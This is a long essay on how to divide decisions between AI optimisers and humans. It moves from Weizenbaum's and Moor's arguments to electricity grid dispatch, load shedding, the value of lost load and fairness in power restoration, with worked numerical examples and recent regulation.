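# Where to Draw the Line Between AI Optimisation and Human Moral Decisions

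## The distinction and the first attempts to draw it

Many people are content to let a program choose when a power grid switches from a gas plant to a wind farm, but would object to a program choosing whether a convicted person goes to prison. The common explanation is that running a grid is a technical matter, sending someone to prison is a moral one, and people should make the moral decisions. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this explanation since at least the 1970s. They disagree about what makes a decision moral, and many decisions are both technical and moral.

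Operational optimisation means choosing the settings of a system that best meet a stated aim within stated limits. A moral decision settles what people are due, or whose interests give way when they conflict. A judgement about a person is a decision about an individual's conduct, deserts, needs or prospects. Sentencing is both a moral decision and a judgement about a person, but some moral decisions are not judgements about a person, such as a council's decision to route a bypass through one village to spare another.

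### What an optimiser does, and where people stand

An optimiser needs an aim, some limits and a way of searching. Take an invented case, a pharmacy with one delivery van. The limits are the length of the driver's shift and the space in the van. The aim takes the form of an objective function, the formula that fixes what counts as better or worse. Suppose it adds the minutes the van spends on the road, D, to the minutes by which medicines arrive late, L, and multiplies the lateness by a number w:

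score = D + w × L, where a lower score is better.

The program calculates a score for each permitted route and picks the route with the lowest. One route takes 100 minutes and reaches an outlying village 30 minutes late. Another takes 120 minutes and is late for nobody. If w is 0.5, the scores are 115 and 120, so the program picks the first route and the village gets its medicines late. If w is 1, the scores are 130 and 120, so it picks the second and the medicines arrive on time. The choice changes when w passes two thirds.

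The number w is a value weight, meaning it sets how much one good or one person's interest counts against another. The search takes w as given. Whoever entered it decided how much the villagers' waiting counts against the driver's time, and may well have thought of it as a tuning parameter.

People can play three roles in such a system. They can set the aim, which here means choosing the formula and w. They can decide a single case by looking at today's patients and picking today's route. Or they can provide human review, which means checking the machine's output with the power to change it, before or after it takes effect. If the pharmacist only sets the formula, each day's route is a solely automated decision, one that takes effect without a person having weighed the case. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, imagines a mixed arrangement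 in which people work out the rules, machines apply them, and the hard cases go back to people.

Which place a person occupies matters a good deal. A reviewer who only checks that the van took the lowest-scoring route will approve every route that a bad w produces. So the demand that "a human should decide", including as a legal right, is incomplete until someone specifies what the human should decide.

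### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. Some users believed the computer was intelligent, which troubled him. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Bruce Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes it as a book about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do.

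Weizenbaum's examples were judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He granted that computers can produce both, and that some might be correct. He argued that people should still not give computers this work, because a computer would reach its answers, in the words that David Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Most complaints about automated decisions concern an error or a bias, and no longer apply once engineers have fixed it. Weizenbaum's objection would still apply, because it does not depend on accuracy. Taken without qualification, it also has the awkward implication that the worst human judge is preferable to the best possible program.

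Weizenbaum supports it partly by contrasting deciding with choosing. Deciding, in his usage, is a computational activity that a programmer could eventually write down. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. According to the Social Science Research Council's page on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw the capacity to choose as what ultimately makes us human. In a passage that Berry also quotes, Weizenbaum denied that "judgment" is the proper word for a computer's output, since logic alone determines it and only one outcome is possible. However, the contrast does not separate humans from machines very neatly, because humans also decide in this sense, as when a judge reads a mandatory sentence off a table.

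John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote a hostile review of the book, which he took to claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had set no upper bound on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued instead that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. The book also makes a more modest argument, that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. This modest argument would no longer apply if someone found a way to make a computer wise, whereas the claim worded "always and necessarily" allows no such exception.

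The exchange with McCarthy brought out a further reason, which concerns the effect on the patient. McCarthy could see no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He held that an individual is dehumanised whenever others treat him as less than a whole person, and he feared that a patient in the care of a machine would come to regard himself as a mere object. He stated this as a belief and gave no evidence of how patients respond. His own illustration also weakens his argument somewhat. He described surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. If he is right, a human therapist makes it possible but not certain that the patient will be regarded as a person,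 though that possibility may still be enough to matter.

The two men did agree that computers should not do a task that nobody should do at all. Some objections to a machine's decision are really objections to the decision itself, and would apply equally if a civil servant made it by hand.

### Moor's test of competence

Three years later the philosopher James Moor (1979) took an empirical approach in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He first asked whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at a course of action, as a coin toss does. In a broad sense, it also includes finding the options, weighing them, and selecting one on that basis. Moor thought computers could do this too, and gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial,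 a sum of terms that each stood for some configuration of pieces and squares. Over many games, some against itself, the program altered the weights on the terms and became good enough to beat a human champion.

Samuel's polynomial has the same general form as the pharmacy's formula. But Samuel's program could test its weights by whether it won, while the pharmacy cannot learn how much the villagers' waiting ought to count from any number of deliveries. Moor did not draw out this difference.

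Moor also rejects the argument that humans are the only real deciders because they use the computers. In his view, it confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the power, which came from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, yet the president is still a decision maker. People can likewise delegate decisions to a computer, and when they do, they delegate control.

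Moor thought that how well computers make decisions compared with people had to be investigated case by case. He saw no justification for the 1958 prediction by the artificial intelligence pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that machines would soon cover the whole range of human thought, or for the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. In Moor's account, the evidence that would settle the question for a given task depends on the kind of standard that applies.

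Under clear standards, an observer can class every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. In horse racing, for example, a bettor can be judged almost entirely on the record of past decisions, and one who reliably picks winners hardly needs to explain them. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions cannot be classified this way. Moor's examples include choosing a career and a professor's grading. Nobody can count the professor's "correct" grades, but one can ask for the reasons behind each grade and see whether they hold up. As standards become fuzzier, a record establishes less and more depends on justification. Most decisions lie between the extremes.

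Moor argued that a computer could meet the fuzzy test as well, and pointed to MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Physicians often had to start treatment before the bacteria had been identified for certain, and experts sometimes disagreed about the right therapy. MYCIN had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. It prompted for information such as laboratory results, allergies and kidney function, recommended a therapy, and could then display the rules it had used. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

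That figure shows a limit of the method, because it measures agreement with experts who disagree among themselves. A program that had become better than its examiners would lose marks for it. It is also unclear what a justification is evidence of. MYCIN displayed the rules that had produced its advice, but Berry notes that the reasoning of a system such as ChatGPT is often opaque, partly because its training data is hidden and partly because the processing is hard to follow. An excellent written justification from such a system might have little to do with how it reached the answer. Moor held that good enough performance, including justifications, can establish competence without an examination of how the program works. That seems right for a horse race, but less so where the justification is most of the evidence.

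Moor then applied this framework to Weizenbaum. A computer may be an outsider to human life, he argued, but assuming it must therefore decide badly confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may know better than anyone in an isolated community how to treat its sick, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at decisions about infections. Moor also objected that Weizenbaum had not made clear what he meant by "bases". Weizenbaum might have meant the machine's internal workings or the reasons it could give, but he had not shown that people must always reject either. Moor wrote that a computer could conceivably support its judicial decisions with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice, though this may never happen.

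Moor's argument answers Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily" if that claim is about competence, but it does not address the rest of Weizenbaum's case. Weizenbaum had already allowed that the computer might be right, and his worry about the patient who comes to see himself as an object concerns what it is like to be subject to the decision. Moor treated reasons as evidence about the decision maker, but a defendant may also want to dispute them.

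The same empirical attitude made Moor suspicious of computers in practice. He thought a computer's output should carry no weight until someone had tested its competence at the task. For example, a company spokesman might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when the program only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. The managers chose both the size of the cut and the rule, and the announcement obscured their responsibility. Moor added that even people who work directly with a computer may accept its output too uncritically, a tendency now usually called automation bias.

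### Three maxims and one reservation

People might have reason to make a decision themselves even when a machine could make it well. Moor considered three rules that would reserve decisions for humans, but rejected each as a general rule.

One proposed rule is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People value choosing for themselves, and even a competent computer would make their lives worse by telling them which shoe to put on first. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than people can, and so prevent much death and suffering, that benefit would outweigh people's wish to decide.

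Another rule would bar computers from making any decision that humans can make more competently. Moor objected that some work, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be morally better to spare people the experience, even if computers made somewhat worse decisions.

The maxim he found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions which humans cannot override. As a counterexample, he imagined that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year, that computer drivers kill far fewer, and that the accident rate soars whenever a human takes back the wheel. There would then be a persuasive moral and prudential case for removing the override. This is an argument against human review itself, at least for tasks of this kind, and Schneier gives a real example of the pattern. For a while, a good human paired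 with a good chess computer could beat either one alone, but now the best computer wins without a human partner.

Even for cars, fewer deaths may not be decisive. A reader signing himself Colin commented beneath Schneier's essay that a society might understandably find the deaths that driverless cars cause less acceptable than the larger number it has today. In each of his counterexamples, Moor also stipulates that the machine's decisions reduce death, suffering or drudgery, which nobody disputes are bad. The counterexamples show that the maxims fail as universal rules, but they are much less useful for judging sentencing, where people dispute what a better outcome would be.

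Moor himself held that computers should make decisions wherever doing so best serves human goals and values. But he thought they should never decide what the basic goals and values are, such as human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth, or how these rank against each other. By definition, there is nothing further by which to assess basic values. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they have every reason to stop computers from changing those ends, for instance by promoting the welfare of computers at the expense of human welfare. He thought people would lose little by this prohibition, since humans themselves seldom revise their basic values.

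Moor argued that the computers he had in mind are not persons, so they may cause an outcome but are not legally or morally responsible for it, and "one cannot sue a computer". People therefore have a duty to keep asking what the machine's competence is, how anyone has shown it, and why, given human values, a machine should make the decision at all. Moor expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking.

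### Whether values can stay on the human side

Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes this conclusion. She argues that we cannot reserve the choice of values and goals for humans as Moor proposed, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

In MYCIN, for example, a rule that recommends a drug before anyone has identified the bacteria depends on a judgment about how much risk from the drug a patient should bear for the sake of early treatment. The program's 200 rules contain a ranking of basic values, though no one deliberately made one, and every recommendation applies it. In a program that adjusts its own weights, as Samuel's did, the ranking could change without anyone choosing to change it.

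Moor could answer that the physicians and programmers who wrote the rules made those choices, and the computer only applied them. This is fair for MYCIN and the pharmacy van, but less so where the weights come from training. His reservation also covers "priorities" among values, and its scope depends on how finely one reads that word. If it means only a broad ranking, such as life before convenience, the prohibition demands as little as he thought, but almost everything contentious falls outside it. If it includes the rate at which one good trades against another, the prohibition covers every program with a value weight that no person set deliberately, so it protects more but is no longer so undemanding. Johnson's objection is strongest against the first reading, under which people could believe they had kept the value decisions for themselves while the program's weights settled most of the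 conflicts.

The philosopher Atay Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives a reason to think that there are often no correct weights to assign to competing values. Drawing on the work of Ruth Chang, he describes someone who must choose between life as a musician and life as an accountant, where only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. Neither job seems better overall. They are not equally good either, because if they were, an extra $500 a year would make the accountant's job better, and it need not. Such options are "on a par", and no amount of data will reveal which is right. An algorithm could easily output an answer, but Kozlovski argues that the person would lose the chance to commit to one of the two lives and so become someone who puts art, or security, first.

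One objection is that the chooser is merely unsure how much she values each thing, and a $500 raise is too small to outweigh her uncertainty. The argument also seems strongest for decisions about one's own life. A defendant does not decide how mercy is weighed against deterrence, whether a judge or a program does the weighing. But Kozlovski extends the argument to companies and societies, which also have to decide what they stand for. There it supports Moor's reservation, because if no weight is correct in advance, somebody has to adopt one and answer for it.

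### Four candidate lines

Schneier draws the line between fact and judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and the more accurate tool should answer it. Questions such as what immigration policy is proper, or how to weigh one person's right to play music against a neighbour's right to quiet, have no factual answer, and he expects people to keep deciding them. The pharmacy's route involves both kinds of question, since the driving times are facts and w is a judgement.

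Drawing the line between clear and fuzzy standards would leave machines the decisions that an observer can later judge right or wrong. Moor offered the distinction only as a guide to evidence, so using it as a boundary goes further than he did. The proposal would also have to account for decisions that start from a checkable prediction but use it in a way that nobody can check.

One way to draw the line is by stakes. People could delegate the choice of toothpaste or lunch and keep the choice of where to live or whom to marry. Kozlovski rejects this line because people already let automated systems trade stocks, drive cars and determine who is eligible for a loan. A defender could answer that some of those delegations were mistakes.

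The last candidate separates things from persons, letting machines run equipment but requiring people to judge people. It has roots in Weizenbaum's remark about treating someone as less than a whole person. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* provides another basis for it, arguing that a computer's decisions need not be morally worse than a person's but differ in kind, because a computer that has never felt pain cannot grasp the full weight of a moral reason. However, decisions about equipment also affect people, as when a grid runs short and an operator has to choose which district loses power.

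## Electricity grids: choosing the source and choosing who loses power

Choosing which power plants run is a standard example of a decision people are content to leave to a machine. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, and a large grid has too many plants for anyone to compare the possible combinations by hand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand, handles about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). When there is not enough power for everyone, ERCOT has to order blackouts, and the utilities that carry out the order have to choose which customers lose power.

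### Economic dispatch and the price of carbon

Engineers call the choice of plants economic dispatch. In its simplest form, a program chooses the output P of each plant to minimise

total cost = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₙPₙ

where c is what a plant charges per megawatt-hour (MWh). Total output must equal demand, no plant may exceed its capacity, and no line may carry more power than it can safely bear. The program fills the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest, and so on until it has met demand. It departs from this order only where a line is full or a plant cannot change its output quickly enough.

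Suppose a small grid needs 100 MW and has two plants that can each produce 80 MW. The coal plant costs $30/MWh and emits 1.0 tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh. The gas plant costs $40/MWh and emits 0.4 tonnes. With no price on carbon, coal runs at its full 80 MW and gas supplies the other 20. An hour of power costs $3,200 and emits 88 tonnes.

With a carbon price of p dollars per tonne, coal costs 30 + p and gas costs 40 + 0.4p. The two are equal when 0.6p = 10, or when p is about $16.70. Above that price gas is cheaper, so gas runs at 80 MW and coal at 20. The hour then costs $3,800 before the carbon charge, and emissions fall to 52 tonnes. Avoiding 36 tonnes of emissions costs an extra $600.

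Whether avoiding those 36 tonnes is worth $600 depends on how much harm they do and how much that harm counts against higher bills. As with the pharmacy's w, whoever sets p makes the moral choice, and the optimiser only applies it. Leaving p out of the formula amounts to choosing a price of zero for emissions.

An economist could set p by adding up the damage that a tonne causes. Much of that work is empirical, such as estimating how far a tonne raises temperatures and what the warming does to harvests. But the total also depends on how much a loss in 2100 counts against a loss today, and on whether a dollar lost by a poor farmer counts the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. Economists cannot answer either question with climate data. A carbon price also leaves out other harms, such as the soot that the coal plant's neighbours breathe.

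The ordinary view of dispatch still seems right about daily operation. Once p is fixed, a person would probably add nothing by choosing the plants by hand, since she would either choose the same plants more slowly or choose others at greater cost. People might be more useful for checking the inputs, though even there their advantage is doubtful. ERCOT found that erroneous input data caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. It is developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster.

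### What AI does on the grid, and what operators still do

People write a dispatch program's formula and limits, so the program does not have to learn anything. Machine learning has mostly entered grid operations alongside it, especially in forecasting. By August 2025 ERCOT had two such tools, which forecast the charge held in Texas's batteries and the demand of large consumers that can vary their use, from two hours to a week ahead. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that forecasting a spike in demand hours or days ahead lets operators schedule reserves and avoid stress that could lead to rolling blackouts. Better forecasts therefore reduce how often anyone has to choose who loses power, which may matter more than improving how they choose.

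AI also controls equipment directly, mostly at the edges of the network. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes industrial parks where software from the Chinese company Envision continuously balances solar panels, batteries and grid power. In Germany, the utility Stadtwerk am See worked with research institutes on prototype AI controllers for local networks. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that such controllers can flatten peaks in demand and prevent congestion, if necessary by reducing how much power local generators may feed in. The project simulated this control with data from an industrial estate. Reducing a generator's output costs its owner money, so even this kind of control involves a small choice about whose interests give way.

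Human operators still largely handle emergencies, though AI tools are beginning to advise them. ERCOT thinks language models could recommend actions such as cutting off customers, but calls the models unreliable for critical applications and wants expert oversight. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is working with Amazon Web Services to test tools that could help operators decide how to shut off power during wildfires, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools that support operators in real time.

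An adviser of this kind is useful only if the operator can tell when to disregard it. ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI partly because the models are hard to interpret. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. If that is true, an operator who approves a recommendation to black out a district may be unable to explain afterwards why that district was chosen.

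On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose the procedures that govern it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order defines an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". This definition assumes that someone has defined those objectives carefully, and a list of uses will not necessarily show how much weight a program gives to different customers.

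Even forecasting can involve such a choice. Brandon Owens, an energy analyst, points out that a model trained on past consumption may predict low demand in poor neighbourhoods where people used little electricity because their access was limited. If the utility then invests where the model predicts growth, those neighbourhoods stay underserved. The forecast could be accurate about what people will use under present conditions, but the utility would be wrong to treat it as a measure of what they need. Owens says such problems are already entering grid operations, but he gives no example.

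### RAND's modelled cold week and its simulations

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to measure some of the benefits. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda et al., 2024) tested AI applications in PyPSA, a computer model of a power system. RAND's account of this line of work describes a model of one very cold week in Europe, when home heating strained the grid.

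The most successful application was load reduction, in which AI adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. It more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Load shifting moves consumption to cheaper hours, for example by running a washing machine in the evening. It had little effect on prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These figures come from a single modelled week of unusual strain, so they are weak evidence about savings over a normal year. Van Soest and colleagues warn that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security across the board.

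RAND also raises the moral concern that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that would maximise the grid's performance. This is a warning about what could happen, not a result of the model. Suppose, for example, that 100 kW is left for heating, a modern flat needs 2 kW to stay warm, and an old house needs 5 kW. That is enough for 50 flats or 20 houses. A program designed to keep as many homes warm as possible will heat the flats, and the people in the old houses, who lose heat fastest, will get none.

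RAND attributes the danger to AI systems' lack of human ethics. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because a clerk following the same instruction would draw up the same list. The clerk might, however, notice who lives in the old houses and object. This is an argument for keeping a person involved, but only if that person considers who lives in the houses and not just the total number of warm homes. It would probably be more reliable to change the formula in advance, for instance by setting a minimum supply for every home.

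*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the grid as a whole suffers when many of its operators use AI. The operators in its simulated grid were generators, which produce power, and aggregators, which supply it to consumers. At each step, one randomly selected operator could change how much power it produced or took on. Operators usually picked the option with the best payoff but occasionally a worse one. Those with AI could choose from every possible option, while those without could only choose options close to what they were already doing.

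The team varied the number of operators with AI from one to twelve of each type, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. The score was the sum of all the operators' payoffs, minus a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. With a few AI-enabled operators, the score climbed to near its maximum and stayed fairly stable. With more of them, it climbed faster, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a much worse state. An operator with a wide choice of actions sometimes made a very large mistake, and the others could not compensate for it. Operators without AI made small mistakes, so they acted as a buffer.

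This result should be treated with caution because it comes from a working paper without formal peer review, the team could not fully reproduce the earlier model it built on, and the "AI" in the simulation is just a wider choice of actions. Three other supposed advantages of AI (deciding faster, staying connected more reliably, and picking the best option more often) did not have the same effect. When the team restricted AI-enabled operators to small changes, the score settled at a stable level, well above the bad state but below the best runs. In this model, then, human operators help because they make small changes, and limiting the machines to small changes provides much of the same protection. This is a good engineering reason for caution, but it does not support the idea that people should make the moral decisions. The score would not reveal a moral problem anyway, because it adds the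 payoffs together regardless of who receives them.

### Load shedding and the value of lost load

When supply falls short and the reserves are gone, operators shed load, which means they deliberately disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. American generators turn at a speed that keeps the grid's frequency at 60 hertz. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out everyone. Nobody disputes that operators should shed load in this situation, but people disagree about which customers should lose power.

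A common way to decide who loses power is to estimate the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted and did not get. Economists estimate it, for example, by asking people what they would pay to avoid an outage or by dividing a sector's economic output by the electricity it uses. An optimiser can then choose the cuts that cover the shortfall at the lowest total cost.

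Suppose the grid is 20 MW short. The value of lost load is $5,000/MWh in district A and $12,000/MWh in district B, and either district is large enough to absorb the whole cut. Cutting only A costs 20 × $5,000 = $100,000 an hour. Splitting the cut equally costs 10 × $5,000 + 10 × $12,000 = $170,000 an hour. Equal treatment therefore costs an extra $70,000 an hour, so an optimiser that minimises cost will cut power only to A.

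The optimiser will also cut A's power in the next hour and in the next shortage, because the formula doesn't account for the outages A has already had. Part of the problem is that the formula is crude. An hour without heating is a nuisance, but ten hours may be dangerous, so the value of lost load should rise as an outage goes on. If A's value starts at $5,000 and rises by $2,000 with each consecutive hour without power, it reaches $13,000 in the fifth hour, and the optimiser switches the cut to B. Some of the apparent demand for fairness is therefore a demand for accurate costs, which an engineer focused on efficiency has good reason to accept.

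The more serious problem is that the $5,000 and $12,000 may reflect income rather than how much people mind losing power. Suppose that the average income is $30,000 in A and $72,000 in B, and that people in both districts would give up the same share of their income to avoid an hour without power. By that measure they mind the outage equally, but B's residents would pay 2.4 times as much, the same ratio as $12,000 to $5,000. The whole $70,000 saving would then be due to the difference in income. If the utility divided each value by average income, an hour without power would count equally in both districts, and an equal split would be no worse than cutting A alone.

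The best defence of the original figures is that cutting only A could leave everyone better off. Compared with the equal split, A loses another $50,000 an hour and B gains $120,000. If B paid A $60,000 an hour, both would come out ahead, and A's residents might well prefer the money. The defence is persuasive when B makes the payment, but otherwise A is subsidising B's supply. Even then, money can replace a freezer full of food, but a payment next month is little use to someone whose medical equipment stops tonight.

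The argument for reserving value weights to people seems strongest in this case. Setting a value of lost load means deciding whose interests give way. No measurement can show that a dollar from a rich household should count the same as a dollar from a poor one, and customers cannot easily escape a bad answer because they all share the same local network. Someone answerable to them should therefore set the weights openly. Moor's view that people should decide priorities among values would cover this choice if "priorities" includes choices this specific.

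The surveys record what it is worth to each customer to keep her own power on, not who she thinks should be cut off when someone has to be. A person could consistently pay a lot to avoid an outage and also think that the rich should take their turn. Customers therefore haven't set the weights by answering the surveys, and a regulator who alters the figures is not necessarily replacing their judgement with hers.

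### Texas in February 2021

In February 2021 a winter storm raised electricity demand across Texas and disabled power plants whose owners had not prepared them for such cold. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered large power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities intended to rotate many of these outages between neighbourhoods, but the shortage was so large that some homes had no power for days while others never lost it.

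*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* examined whether the storm's burden fell equally by income, race and ethnicity. The researchers had no detailed records of who lost power, so they inferred outages from population activity in each census tract, a small area used for official statistics. They also used calls to a city helpline about burst pipes in Harris County, which includes Houston, and visits to restaurants and grocery shops. They found that low-income and minority communities suffered more.

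The direction of this finding is plausible, but the method makes the size of the gap uncertain. Activity in a neighbourhood can fall because the power is out, because the roads are icy, or because residents with cars and money have gone to stay elsewhere. Calls to a helpline depend on who knows about it and who expects an answer. Satellite images of night-time lights or surveys of households would avoid some of these problems, but clouds can obscure the images and people can misremember outages. Studies using different methods could therefore reasonably disagree about how unequal the outages were.

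Even equal outages would not have caused equal harm. *Health Disparities and Climate Change* studied African American communities in Houston and described the storm as the third major blow in recent years, after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. It did not test who lost power, but it gives reason to think a household's losses depend heavily on what it has already been through. A value of lost load based on average willingness to pay would not reflect those differences.

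The unequal pattern could also have arisen without anyone intending it. Utilities usually disconnect a whole feeder, the line that serves a neighbourhood or part of one, and they try to spare feeders that serve hospitals and other essential sites. When they spare a hospital's feeder, everyone else on that line keeps their power too. If essential sites are more common in richer or more central areas, a rule that seems fair will spare those areas more often. It is unclear how much of the Texas pattern this explains, and finding out would require the utilities' switching records.

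### Priorities fixed in advance

Officials and utilities make much of the moral decision about blackouts long before any shortage, when they choose which sites to protect. Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code, for example, provides for blocks of customers to lose power in turn, while sites such as major hospitals can obtain protected status. Because these choices are already made, nobody has to weigh a hospital against a shopping centre during the shortage.

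Officials can write such a list calmly, the public can criticise it, and an operator cannot spare a friend's neighbourhood. But people can also make mistakes in the list that nobody notices until the switches carry them out in a crisis. During a storm in 2021, Texas utilities cut power to some facilities that produced and processed natural gas, because the facilities' operators had not registered them as critical beforehand. This reduced the fuel supply to gas power plants during the shortage.

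The growth of data centres has recently made the order of power cuts a matter of public dispute. In August 2026 PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked federal regulators to let it cut power to new data centres before households in a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*, the rule would apply to new sites of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. They would receive compensation at half the penalty rate that PJM pays other customers for cutting demand in full emergencies. PJM cannot disconnect individual sites itself, so utilities and state governments would have to do so.

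A formula based on willingness to pay might well produce the opposite order, since the owner of a data centre may be willing to pay far more per megawatt-hour than a family can. PJM's proposal still puts households first. It also gives the data centres advance notice, a way to avoid the rule and some compensation, which answers several of the objections to cutting district A.

The proposal appears to have failed. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the partisan magazine *The New American*, reported in October that federal regulators had rejected a plan, apparently this one, to make data centres bear more of the burden. Texas has taken a different course in at least one case. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) describes a final order of July 2026 that requires a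 data centre to cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. A regulator has to make such decisions in public, and people can challenge them more easily than a number inside an optimiser.

Some load shedding happens too fast for a person to take part. Relays in substations measure the grid's frequency, and if it falls below a set threshold, such as 59.3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid, they disconnect particular feeders within a fraction of a second. The World Economic Forum article gives response times of minutes for human operators and milliseconds for AI-enabled systems. Relays of this kind were in use long before modern AI and usually follow a fixed rule.

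When a relay cuts power, that is a solely automated decision in the sense used for the pharmacy van. It determines whose interests are overridden, and it can leave thousands of people without heat before anyone has seen an alarm. Still, no serious movement wants to put a person in charge of each relay, because the whole grid might collapse before that person could decide. Relays are therefore a counterexample to the claim that a person must make every moral decision at the moment it takes effect.

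Relays are a less damaging counterexample to more careful versions of the claim. Engineers chose the thresholds and the feeders, and anyone with access to the settings can work out in advance exactly what the relay will do. The relay also cuts off a feeder without any information about the conduct or needs of the people on it, so it does not judge them. An AI controller that selected feeders in real time using weights learned from data would be just as fast but would lack this predictability. That people accept relays is no reason to accept such a controller unless someone can establish what its priorities are.

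### Research on fairer cuts and repairs

Engineers have begun to build fairness into optimisers. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) observes that optimisation is utilitarian by default, because it maximises a total regardless of how that total is divided. On power networks, this disadvantages some customers because of where they are on the line.

Treating every unit of electricity as equally valuable does not solve the problem, because it gives more weight to people who use more electricity. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) simulates the repair of a damaged grid with seven areas over 24 hours. Under a plan that maximised the total benefit, crews first repaired the lines that helped the areas with the third- and fourth-largest demand. Areas with lower demand could wait longer, even when they had no other source of power.

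*Fairly Wired* (2025) works towards an alternative called leximin, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then does the same for the next worst-off, and so on. For districts A and B, the result depends on how "worst-off" is measured. If it is measured in megawatts lost, each district loses 10 MW and the cost is $170,000 an hour, as before. If it is measured in dollars lost, A gives up about 14.1 MW and B about 5.9 MW, so each loses about $70,600 an hour, for a total of about $141,000. The second version sounds fair and is cheaper, but it takes more than twice as much power from A as from B. If power is valued less in A only because incomes there are lower, the rule cuts more power to the poorer district because it is poorer. Someone therefore still has to decide what a fairness rule should equalise.

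It is also unclear how much fairness slows or reduces power restoration in practice. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) compares dividing a network among repair efforts by equity with dividing it by distance. It reports that the equity-based method restored power faster and brought cumulative unserved demand down to about 2% over a simulated 30-day period. This is encouraging, but dividing a network by distance is a rough method that leaves room for improvement on every measure. Beating it does not show that a fair plan can match one designed to restore as much power as possible, which by definition no plan can beat on that total.

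When efficiency and fairness conflict, somebody has to decide how much efficiency to give up. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* mentions a control scheme that switches between an "optimal" mode and a "fair" mode according to a preset level of acceptable economic benefit for the network operator. That level is another value weight because it determines when customers are treated fairly.

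### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

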